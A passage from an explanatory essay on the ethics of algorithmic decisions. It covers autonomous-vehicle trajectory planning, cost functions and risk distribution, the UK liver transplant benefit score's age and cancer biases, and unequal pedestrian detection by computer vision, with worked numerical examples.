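2. Software sorts the readings into objects and estimates what each one is, where it is and how fast it is moving.
3. A prediction program estimates where each object might be over the next few seconds.
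4. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, generates many possible paths. It scores each with a formula called the cost function and picks the path with the lowest score.
5. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second, then starts again from the first step.

If the planner runs ten times a second, a car at 50 kilometers an hour moves 1.4 meters between plans and makes about 17 plans while braking to a stop. The best-scoring path can change from one plan to the next because a pedestrian has stepped back or the sensors have a clearer view.

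Each step adds uncertainty. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a car needs several types of sensor, not just cameras, but even good sensors give only probabilities. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that calculates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that no vehicle is in its blind spot. The first two figures give a 63% chance that someone will run out. Whether the car should change lanes also depends on how bad each possible collision would be and whether slowing down a little would give it time to look again.

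Roff expected driverless cars to handle such problems with a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, the car cannot fully observe the state of the world, so it keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

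Suppose the car estimates a 60% chance that a pedestrian is about to step out, or odds of 3 to 2. The next image shows her leaning forward, which is three times as likely if she is about to step out as if she is going to wait, so the odds rise to 9 to 2, or 82%. Then she looks straight at the car, which is four times as likely if she is going to wait, and the odds fall to 9 to 8, or 53%. Meanwhile, the car can slow down a little, which delays it only slightly if she waits and helps a lot if she steps out.

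The planner keeps revising its choice among many uncertain options, so nothing in the software resembles the bystander's switch in the trolley problem. Roff adds that solving these planning models exactly often takes too much computation. Engineers therefore use approximations, which cannot guarantee that the car will find the best action.

This describes the software well, but the moral question remains. If one path is riskier for a cyclist and another is riskier for a passenger, a planner that compares their scores trades one person's safety against the other's, even if both risks are tiny. Roff accepts that somebody has to specify what the system should pursue, because "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." In the classic design, much of that answer is in the cost function.

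### Putting numbers on bad events

Goodall reproduces an example of such scoring from a Google patent. A driverless car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see the light, but this carries risks. The patent gives each bad event a magnitude and multiplies it by the event's probability to get a penalty.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
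|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses useful information from a camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses useful information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
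| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The first six penalties add up to 8, so the car should move if a view of the light is worth more than 8. If the car plans to turn right, the total is 58, and nearly all of it comes from the turn.

These numbers imply exchange rates, as do language models' choices between lives in different countries. Hitting a pedestrian counts as 2,000 times as bad as interfering with the turn, so the car would accept almost a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting someone to keep its turn. That would be appalling in a real car, and Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples. But any cost function that adds up safety and delay implies an exchange rate between them, whether or not its designers have worked it out.

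Governments use exchange rates too. When Goodall was writing, the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of a death at $9.4 million and an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and overtaking now instead of waiting for a wider stretch of road adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist. Avoiding that risk is worth 9.4 cents, so by these values a car with one passenger should wait up to about 25 seconds. With four passengers it should wait only about 6 seconds, because the delay costs four times as much.

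According to Goodall, investigators can use explicit numbers to trace why a car behaved as it did, and its makers can then adjust the settings. Explicit numbers also avoid a problem with strict rankings. A car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third might speed up for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would have led to a much milder crash.

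However, maximizing safety alone can be unfair. If a car that did this had to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one was wearing a helmet, it would always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Goodall uses this imagined case to test a cost function, much as Hedden used the coins to test criteria of fairness.

### How much a car can do in 12 meters

The distance a car needs to stop depends on the square of its speed:

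stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 50 kilometers an hour, a car covers 13.9 meters a second. If it brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 meters per second every second, it stops in 13.9² / 16, or about 12 meters. From 60 kilometers an hour it would need about 17 meters, and after 12 meters it would still be going 33 kilometers an hour. Any delay before the brakes act adds to these distances.

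Davnall's case for braking in a straight line depends on how tires grip the road. Braking and turning both use the same limited grip, so a car that turns hard cannot also brake as hard as possible. In a simplified form, the limit is

braking² + turning² ≤ grip²

If a car's tires can provide 8 meters per second squared of acceleration in total and the car uses 6 of it to turn, about 5.3 is left for braking. Suppose the car is doing 50 kilometers an hour and someone is standing 9.6 meters ahead. If it brakes in a straight line, it will hit that person at about 23 kilometers an hour. If it swerves, it will have moved 2 meters to the side by the time it reaches them, which is perhaps enough to miss. But it will still be going about 39 kilometers an hour, and it will be heading towards whatever is beside the road.

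That difference matters because a pedestrian's risk of dying rises steeply with the car's speed. In a study by Rosén and Sander that Davnall cites, the risk was more than twice as high at an impact speed of 50 kilometers an hour as at 40, and more than five times as high as at 30. A swerving car is also more likely to skid, and a sliding tire usually grips less well than a rolling one. If the car spins, it may hit something side-on, which is much worse for the people inside. In another study Davnall cites, 3% of drivers in frontal impacts at 30 miles an hour died, compared with 25% in side impacts.

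The car would also need a great deal of information to know that swerving was worth it. Its sensors scan a crowd from the side and may not detect how many people are standing behind those in front. This makes it hard to apply the idea, which Davnall accepts is tempting, that some number of people ahead would justify swerving towards one person. Schoolchildren who have run into the road may also jump back onto the sidewalk just as the car swerves onto it.

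This argument is persuasive when the car will hit something whatever it does and no other vehicle is involved. It doesn't cover Nyholm and Smids' runaway truck, because stopping does little to soften a collision with a heavy truck that is still moving. Davnall calls the risks in that case "absurdly complex" and suggests only that braking is unlikely to make things worse. The argument also runs into difficulty when another vehicle is following too closely. If a loose tarpaulin blows in front of the car while a truck is right behind it, braking as hard as possible could cause a serious crash, even though hitting the tarpaulin would be harmless.

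Davnall also advises against swerving for a lone pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, since the verge might hide a ditch or the tires might slip. This is less convincing, because a detailed map and a wide, dry, empty lane might give good reason to expect that the car could steer around the pedestrian safely. Engineers have designed emergency systems that steer as well as brake. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) included one in its simulations for cyclists and pedestrians, though the sample for steering was small. A simulation published by Waymo (2026) shows its car evading a vehicle driving the wrong way. Braking in a straight line therefore seems a sensible default for only one type of emergency.

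Lawlor (2022) reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, arguing that even people who think the bystander may divert the trolley have good reason to oppose automated vehicles swerving in dilemmas.

### Three rules, two rankings

A planner that estimates risks can compare braking and swerving case by case. For example, it can calculate the expected harm of each option by multiplying the probability of each possible injury by its severity, then adding up the results for everyone at risk. Severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible).

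Suppose a car can brake in a straight line, with a 0.3 chance of hitting a pedestrian at low speed, or swerve, with a 0.1 chance of hitting a cyclist much harder. It could also scrape along a guardrail, with a 0.5 chance of slightly injuring each of its three passengers.

| Path | Chance of injury | Severity | Risk to each person | Expected harm | Worst possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
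| Brake (one pedestrian) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Swerve (one cyclist) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Scrape the guardrail (three passengers) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

Braking has the lowest expected harm, but only slightly. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 0.08 instead of 0.1, the expected harm of swerving would be 0.056, and the car would swerve. A prediction program could easily be wrong by two percentage points, so in close cases the outcome may depend more on prediction errors than on the choice of moral theory.

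A second rule chooses the path whose worst possible injury is least severe, which moves the guardrail from last place to first. A third rule caps the risk to any one person. If the cap is 0.05, it excludes braking and swerving, leaving only the guardrail. Both rules accept a higher total expected harm to spare one person a larger share.

Each rule also has a weakness. Because the second rule doesn't account for probability, it would rank swerving last even if the chance of hitting the cyclist were one in a million. The cap doesn't limit how many people are put at risk, so it would allow a path that exposed ten people to a risk of 0.04 each, for a total expected harm of 0.4. A designer might therefore want to combine the rules.

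### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that takes ethics into account when choosing a driverless car's trajectory. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

Their planner estimates how badly a collision would injure someone from physical quantities such as mass, speed and angle. It begins with how abruptly the collision would change each party's velocity:

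change in A's velocity = [mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)] × speed of A relative to B

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 40 kilometers an hour, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 38 kilometers an hour and the car's by about 2. The planner converts each change into an injury severity between 0 and 1, using curves fitted to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for people on foot or on bicycles. It ignores age and gender. It doesn't need a special rule to favor cyclists, because their larger change in velocity already raises their estimated injury severity.

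A neural network, a type of program that learns from examples, predicts where other road users may go, and the planner uses this to estimate the chance of each collision. Multiplying chance by severity gives each person's risk. The planner then applies five principles. Four of them form a cost for each path:

risk cost = w₁ × (average risk) + w₂ × (average difference in risk between two people) + w₃ × (worst possible injury)^γ − w₁ × (discount for responsibility)

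The first term favors paths with less risk overall, the second favors equality and the third protects the worst-off. The exponent γ is at least 1 and reduces the influence of the third term, which would otherwise give too much weight to very unlikely injuries. The last term gives less weight to risks to people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never reduces that weight to zero.

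The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit and staying behind them would not, the car has to stay behind. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and chooses the path with the lowest risk cost.

However, the equality term can make the planner choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.04 and 0, and another gives both a risk of 0.04. If average risk and the equality term have equal weight and the paths are otherwise the same, the first path's total is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 and the second's is 0.04 + 0 = 0.04. The planner minimizes the total, so it would choose the second path. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Giving average risk more than twice the weight of the equality term would prevent it in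 this example.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations the researchers designed.

Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision would injure them more. The harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, although the two planners caused similar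 harm to other road users overall. The researchers attribute this mismatch between risk and harm to errors in their risk model and the small number of crashes.

The simulation shows that a planner can protect others while adding little risk to its passengers, at least when its risk estimates are good. But the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle, which remains untested. The principle would also be hard to apply, because the car cannot tell whether someone who runs into the road is careless or fleeing an attacker.

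Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, but they did not recommend particular weights or a maximum risk and left that choice to social consensus. Later researchers have changed other parts of the design. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) improved the prediction of where other road users will go, and *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposed evaluating planned paths by how well they fit human reasons. Neither change determines how much weight a manufacturer should give equality.

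### Driving learned from examples

Some newer cars may have no such weights to set. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026) explains that in end-to-end driving, a neural network handles everything from recognizing the surroundings to planning the path and controlling the vehicle. In the simplest version, the training data are recordings of people driving, and the label is what the driver did next.

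Suppose the drivers in the recordings usually left cyclists 1.5 meters of room, but only 1 meter when there was an oncoming car. The network will learn to do roughly the same. It will then trade the cyclist's safety against the passengers' at a rate that nobody chose or wrote down. Goodall recommends looking up the weight given to cyclists, but here an investigator would have to infer it from how the car behaves.

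But developers do more than copy human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The system has a Driver, a Simulator that creates situations for training and testing, and a Critic that evaluates the driving, all derived from the same large AI model. Waymo published this description after a few deadly incidents involving pets, according to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025). In *Waymo AI*, a set of notes on Waymo's post, bengravell interprets the Critic as the source of the reward from which the Driver learns, and mentions a separate safety check on the Driver's output.

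If that is right, some of the trade-offs come from the Critic. People at the company still have to decide what counts as good driving, even if a trained model applies their standard. Basl and Behrends think this choice of a training regime is the one designers really face.

In August 2026, Waymo described a division between "thinking fast" and "thinking slow". A fast system combines the sensor readings and controls the car from moment to moment. A slower one, based on a model trained on both images and text, reasons about rare and complicated scenes. This is one way to use a language model that takes a second or more to respond, because the car can brake without waiting for it.

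Companies disagree about how much to leave to a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, who oversees the software in Waymo's cars, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on such networks was risky, since "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He was also promoting Waymo's own approach. The London company Wayve, which has raised $2.8 billion, is offering carmakers a system that "learns like humans" (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026).

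Nvidia combines the two approaches. According to Nikkei Business, a conventional system and a reasoning model each propose a path, and a third component compares the paths and picks one in real time. The reasoning model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, which Nvidia reduces to about 2 billion for use in a car. The model can also generate explanations of its decisions in words. These could help investigators, but Madur's tests of language models suggest that they may not give the real cause of what the car did.

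Repeated testing is a better way to discover a learned system's trade-offs. Waymo's newest simulator generates camera and lidar images of events that may never have happened. With a tool like this, a developer could run a paired audit like those done with résumés, but with road users. The developer could simulate the same near-collision 10,000 times with a cyclist on the left and a truck on the right, then swap them and count how often each is hit.

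### The statistical trolley problem

Even a car that never faces a dilemma affects who gets hurt, because it has to decide how fast to drive and where to position itself in its lane. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe driverless cars as implicit ethical agents, machines whose makers constrain them to avoid bad outcomes such as crashes without teaching them ethics. Such a car has no basis for choosing when every path leads to a casualty.

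*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), which the same three researchers helped to write, explains the "statistical trolley problem". A driverless car is traveling between a truck and a cyclist. If it moves a little away from the truck, it is less likely to hit the truck but more likely to hit the cyclist. The difference is negligible on a single trip, but a fleet repeats the move so often that, as with overtaking, it changes how many cyclists get hurt.

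Google has patented a similar technique. In the example Goodall describes, a car with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, although nobody consulted either group. If people with low incomes are more likely to own small, cheap cars, the policy would also shift risk onto poorer people, even though it uses no information about income. Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars could instead use the same technique to give more room to people who are easily injured.

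Awad and colleagues show what is at stake by comparing two imaginary programs that are equally safe overall:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Programs A and B would each prevent 80% of the deaths. Program A would reduce deaths by 81% among passengers and 75% among cyclists. Program B would reduce them by 99% among passengers but only 5% among cyclists, so nearly all the benefit would go to passengers. A planner that minimized only total deaths would rate the two programs equally.

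A rule that no group may end up worse off than it is now would not decide between the two programs either, because both satisfy it. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an expert group for the European Commission, suggests going further and using driverless cars to reduce existing inequalities in risk. For example, a car might give cyclists more space if they suffer a large share of the harm relative to the time they spend on the road. The report treats trolley-style crashes as extreme cases of distributing risk, so a car's behavior in them would follow from how it distributes risk in general.

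Krügel and Uhl surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to find out how people would distribute such risks. Each participant saw a driverless car between two other road users and used a slider to set its position. The middle was the safest place for the car, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Participants tended to move the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two of the slider's 99 steps for each extra person.

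They did almost the same when they imagined sitting in the driverless car themselves, although moving away from the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up survey, 92% understood this. Bonnefon and colleagues had earlier found that people would rather buy a car that protects them whatever happens to others. Perhaps people will accept a slightly higher risk for others' sake but not certain death. However, participants only stated a preference by moving a slider, and none had to buy the car. They gave cyclists only slightly more room than a car with one occupant, and that difference could have been due to chance.

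The statistical trolley problem is also a problem of algorithmic bias. Program B would look excellent in a report that gave only the total number of deaths. To distinguish it from Program A, an auditor would have to count deaths and injuries separately for each type of road user and know how often the cars had encountered cyclists.

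## Biased data in life-and-death systems: livers and pedestrians

The United Kingdom has fewer donated livers than people who need one, and it already uses a formula to choose between patients. Since March 2018, whenever doctors have confirmed a donor's death by brain-stem tests, a computer has ranked most of the adults waiting across the country by how much each would benefit from that donor's liver. By September 2025, surgeons had transplanted about 2,400 livers offered in this order, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

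### A score for each patient and each liver

Under the old system, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centers by region, and each center chose a patient by estimated need. In 2013 the health service asked a working group for the system that would bring the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended ranking patients by benefit:

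Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), each patient's score is based on 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and tumor size, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient's doctors decline it, the patient with the next-highest score gets the offer.

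Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, regardless of score, in the order they registered. Once the computer reaches the ordinary adult patients, it picks one of two lists at random, with a 90% chance of using the list ranked by score and a 10% chance of using a shorter list of people with less typical conditions, ranked by waiting time.

### Counting only five years

Younger patients have more years to gain from a transplant, but in practice the formula favors older patients because both models stop counting after five years. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the five-year limit to the designers' lack of longer follow-up data.

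Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both match the same liver. Without it, the younger patient would live 3 years and the older 1. With it, they would live 30 and 12 years.

| Rule | 30-year-old | 65-year-old | First offer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most years gained over a lifetime | 30 − 3 = 27 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 30-year-old |
| Most years gained within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 65-year-old |
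| Fewest years left without a transplant | 3 | 1 | 65-year-old |

The last two rules agree because the first term of the score barely varies. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so that term is about 4.5 years for nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the second term, how long a patient would live without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a scheme meant to consider benefit as well as need mostly ranks patients by need.

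In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cutoff would understate what younger patients had to gain, and that they "have not yet had the chance to live their lives." As with the American program that predicted cost instead of illness, the fault was in what the model predicted, and a list of its inputs would not have revealed it.

However, a longer window would not simply put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had a transplant with those who did not, and estimated an average gain of 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. These averages also stop at a cutoff, so they probably still understate the gains of the youngest. But they suggest that the scheme's preference for a 65-year-old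 over a 35-year-old comes from the short window, and that a somewhat longer one might produce a near tie.

There is also a good argument for putting need first. The 30-year-old in the example can wait 3 years, but the 65-year-old cannot. Giving the first liver to the older patient saves both if the younger one gets another suitable liver in time. But if new patients with higher scores keep joining the list, she will stay behind them until she is much sicker. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

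### Healthier with cancer

The cutoff was a deliberate simplification, but the score also had a flaw that was closer to a mistake. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticized the score's results in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, the model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it.

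Suppose the model predicts that a patient will live 1 year without a transplant and 4.5 years with one. Her score is the difference, 3.5. Doctors then find a tumor, and the model now predicts 3 years without a transplant. Her score falls to 1.5, which moves her down the list even though she is sicker. During the scheme's first three years, not counting its suspension in the pandemic, livers rarely went to patients with cancer on the basis of this score.

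This probably happened because the designers fitted separate formulas to patients with and without cancer. The cancer patients in the records may have been younger, or healthier in other ways, so their formula started from a better outlook. Each formula could be accurate for its own group and still give absurd results when the computer ranked both groups on one list. Narayanan and colleagues compare this to an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a hospital that trusted the model might have stopped doing so.

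A reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues cites a reply in The Lancet defending the scheme, in which Raj and others pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and that cancer can return after an early transplant. These are reasons to give some cancer patients a lower score, but they don't explain why finding a tumor should lengthen the predicted survival of a patient whose other results have not changed.

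### Lives saved and days waited

The Financial Times investigation, published in November 2023, followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it. When she asked the health service to explain it, officials repeatedly told her she would not understand. She worked out how age affected her score using an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Harrison also co-wrote the Lancet critique.

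The BBC reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer for a liver transplant than patients over 60. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* explains that the algorithm favors people likely to die sooner, who tend to be older. The algorithm did not create the whole gap, though. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients already waited longer before the algorithm was introduced in 2018.

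NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives (BBC account, reproduced by the blog Super Punch, 2024). In a simulation run before the launch, ranking by benefit did reduce deaths on the waiting list and give patients more years of life overall, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies confirmed that the system saved lives, but they suspect that this came from measuring need better or from replacing regional lists with a national one.

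The monitoring figures are less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded between 6% and 12%. The best year had about 40 fewer such patients per 1,000 than before, and the worst year showed no improvement. The pandemic disrupted transplants in between, so comparing before and after cannot isolate the effect of the score. The comparison also cannot settle the complaint about age, because in a count of deaths, a patient who loses 40 years of life counts the same as one who loses 10.

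The health service has changed the scheme slowly. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the score, partly to correct the bias against cancer patients, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. A formal review followed in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, reports in its response, *NLOS*, that a draft recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable in a revised scheme. The draft also proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, along with an appeals process and a calculator anyone could use. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities had asked for a review of how the score weights age.

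Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who also co-wrote the Lancet critique, would help to lead the changes. But the policy in force from October 2025 still lists age among the inputs, and in July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. PSC Support has reason to worry about delay, because the review found that the service had gone more than five years without making some previously agreed adjustments.

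Removing age would stop the score from penalizing a young patient whose test results match an older patient's. The score would still not count the decades she stands to gain, because the five-year cutoff would remain. A score based on need would not count those decades either. That may be the right decision, but it differs from the one the health service announced in 2018.

### A choice between lives, made by rule

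The liver scheme has much of what critics find missing from trolley cases. Its predictions are uncertain, its rule applies to thousands of people, and its designers had years to think about it. It still determines who gets a chance to live. Among the philosophers' cases, it most resembles Foot's scarce drug rather than the runaway tram. Nobody kills the patient who goes without a liver, so the distinction between killing and letting die, which is central to Switch and Footbridge, does not help in choosing who should get one.

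Public surveys about driverless cars would not have predicted this result either, since people mostly favored the young or equal treatment. The designers of the liver scheme did not set out to favor the old, but their choice of follow-up period had that effect, and they had not consulted anyone about the moral question it settled.

Elsewhere in the same policy, the moral choices are explicit. A surgeon can sometimes divide a liver, giving the smaller part to a child and the rest to an adult. If a liver qualifies for division and a suitable child is waiting for the smaller part, surgeons must divide it, even if an adult needs the whole organ. People can object to that rule because anyone who reads it can see whom it favors. The preference for older patients appears nowhere in the policy, so Meredith had to discover it by typing numbers into a calculator.

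Narayanan and colleagues blame the scheme's problems partly on a drift into utilitarian ethics, because predicted benefit is easier to calculate than moral considerations such as what patients deserve. Trivedi's patients thought it especially unfair that people born with liver disease should wait behind people whose drinking had caused theirs. The criticism of utilitarianism is only partly right about age, because a utilitarian who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would count every year and object to the cutoff as strongly as the patient group did.

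Better records could fix that part of the problem. With 20 years of follow-up, the designers could predict something much closer to a lifetime's gain. They would still have to decide whether to maximize years gained, save whoever is nearest to death, or give everyone an equal chance. The scheme already does a little of each, if the random choice between lists counts as giving everyone an equal chance.

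### Pedestrians whom a camera misses

A formula for ranking patients has to put them in some order, but a driverless car can treat groups unequally without ranking anyone, if its software detects some people less reliably than others. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) asks whether the software would detect both the person on the left and the one on the right, and deliberately sets aside which of them the car should hit.

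They used photographs from cars driving in New York and the San Francisco area, and sorted the larger, clearer pedestrians into lighter and darker skin. Then they ran eight versions of two standard detection programs, which draw a box around each person they find. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a human drew:

overlap = area inside both boxes / total area the two boxes cover

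Average precision combines how many people the programs find with how many of their boxes are right. When a box had to overlap the correct box by at least 75% to count as right, the programs scored 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, they scored 92.0% and 91.4%. The programs therefore found both groups about equally often but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people.

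How much this matters depends on how the car uses the box. If a pedestrian is 60 centimeters wide and the program draws a correctly sized box 15 centimeters too far to one side, that box and the correct one share 45 centimeters and together cover 75, an overlap of 60%. The program passes the loose test but fails the strict one. Such an error would hardly delay braking, though the car might misjudge how much room to leave.

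The sample was also small, with only 100 darker-skinned people in the test images. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a gap of five percentage points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They found a similar pattern across many models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and the pattern remained when they excluded people who were partly hidden. The pattern reversed at night, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

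The training data may be part of the cause, since lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people in it by about 3.5 to 1. When the researchers made each darker-skinned example count three times in part of the training, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. An unfair system can sometimes be made fairer without making it worse for the group it favored.

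In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detection programs, using 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. They counted a person as missed if no box reached 50% overlap. The table gives the average share of people missed in their revised 2024 results.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
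| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

The overall differences by sex and skin tone were not statistically significant, but at night six of the eight programs missed significantly more women than men. The skin tone result is more consistent with the earlier study than it first appears. Li and colleagues used that study's labels and the looser test, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap under that test.

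All eight programs failed to detect a much larger share of children than of adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, so a child was about five times as likely as an adult to go undetected. The least accurate program missed 45% of adults and 61% of children.

Children are hard to detect partly because they are small. A 1.1-meter child 20 meters away appears about as tall in an image as a 1.8-meter man 33 meters away. The test images also contained only 591 labeled children, against 19,524 adults, and the main set of night images had 68 children. To check whether this imbalance had produced the result, Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap stayed about the same. This check addresses imbalance in the test images, but it does not show whether the training images included too few children.

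Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images to improve both overall detection and fairness, since the programs did better on both by day. This is worth trying, but the researchers did not test it, and day and night images differ in more than brightness.

### Equal values, unequal detection

Suppose a self-driving car's planner weighs injuries to all people equally, but its detection software detects 95% of the people in one group and 90% of those in another. If a fleet of these cars meets 1,000 people from each group who will be in danger unless the car reacts, it will miss 50 people from the first group and 100 from the second.

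expected harm to a group = people in danger × share missed × chance that a miss leads to a collision × severity of the injury

If one miss in ten leads to a collision, the fleet will hit 5 people from the first group and 10 from the second. Nobody programmed the cars to give less weight to the second group, and an auditor who read the cost function would find that it weights both groups equally.

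Changing the weights would not help, because the planner adds up risks only for people the car has detected. Even if the designers made an injury to someone in the second group count ten times as much, the car would drive exactly as before toward the 100 people it had missed.

The designers could instead lower the confidence level at which the software reports a person. The software would then detect more people in both groups, but the car would also brake more often for shadows and signs, and a driver behind might run into it. Choosing that level means deciding how many needless stops to accept for each additional pedestrian detected. Designers make the same kind of decision when they set the match threshold in face recognition, but here either type of error could cause a collision.

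Here the technical defect and the ethical dilemma become hard to separate. A company that does not know about the gap has a faulty detector, but once it has measured the gap, it has to decide whether to delay the cars, slow them down near schools or at night, or sell them as they are. It faces this choice even without a trolley-style emergency on the road. Each option distributes risk differently among passengers, adults and children.

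### More frames and more sensors

An engineer could fairly object that no driverless car relies on a single photograph. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and each gives it an independent chance to detect a pedestrian. The chance of missing someone five times in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, for the first group and 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, for the second. On average, a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour would go only about 8 centimeters farther before detecting someone in the second group than someone in the first.

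The ratio between the two risks has grown from 2:1 to 32:1, but both are now so small that other dangers would matter far more.

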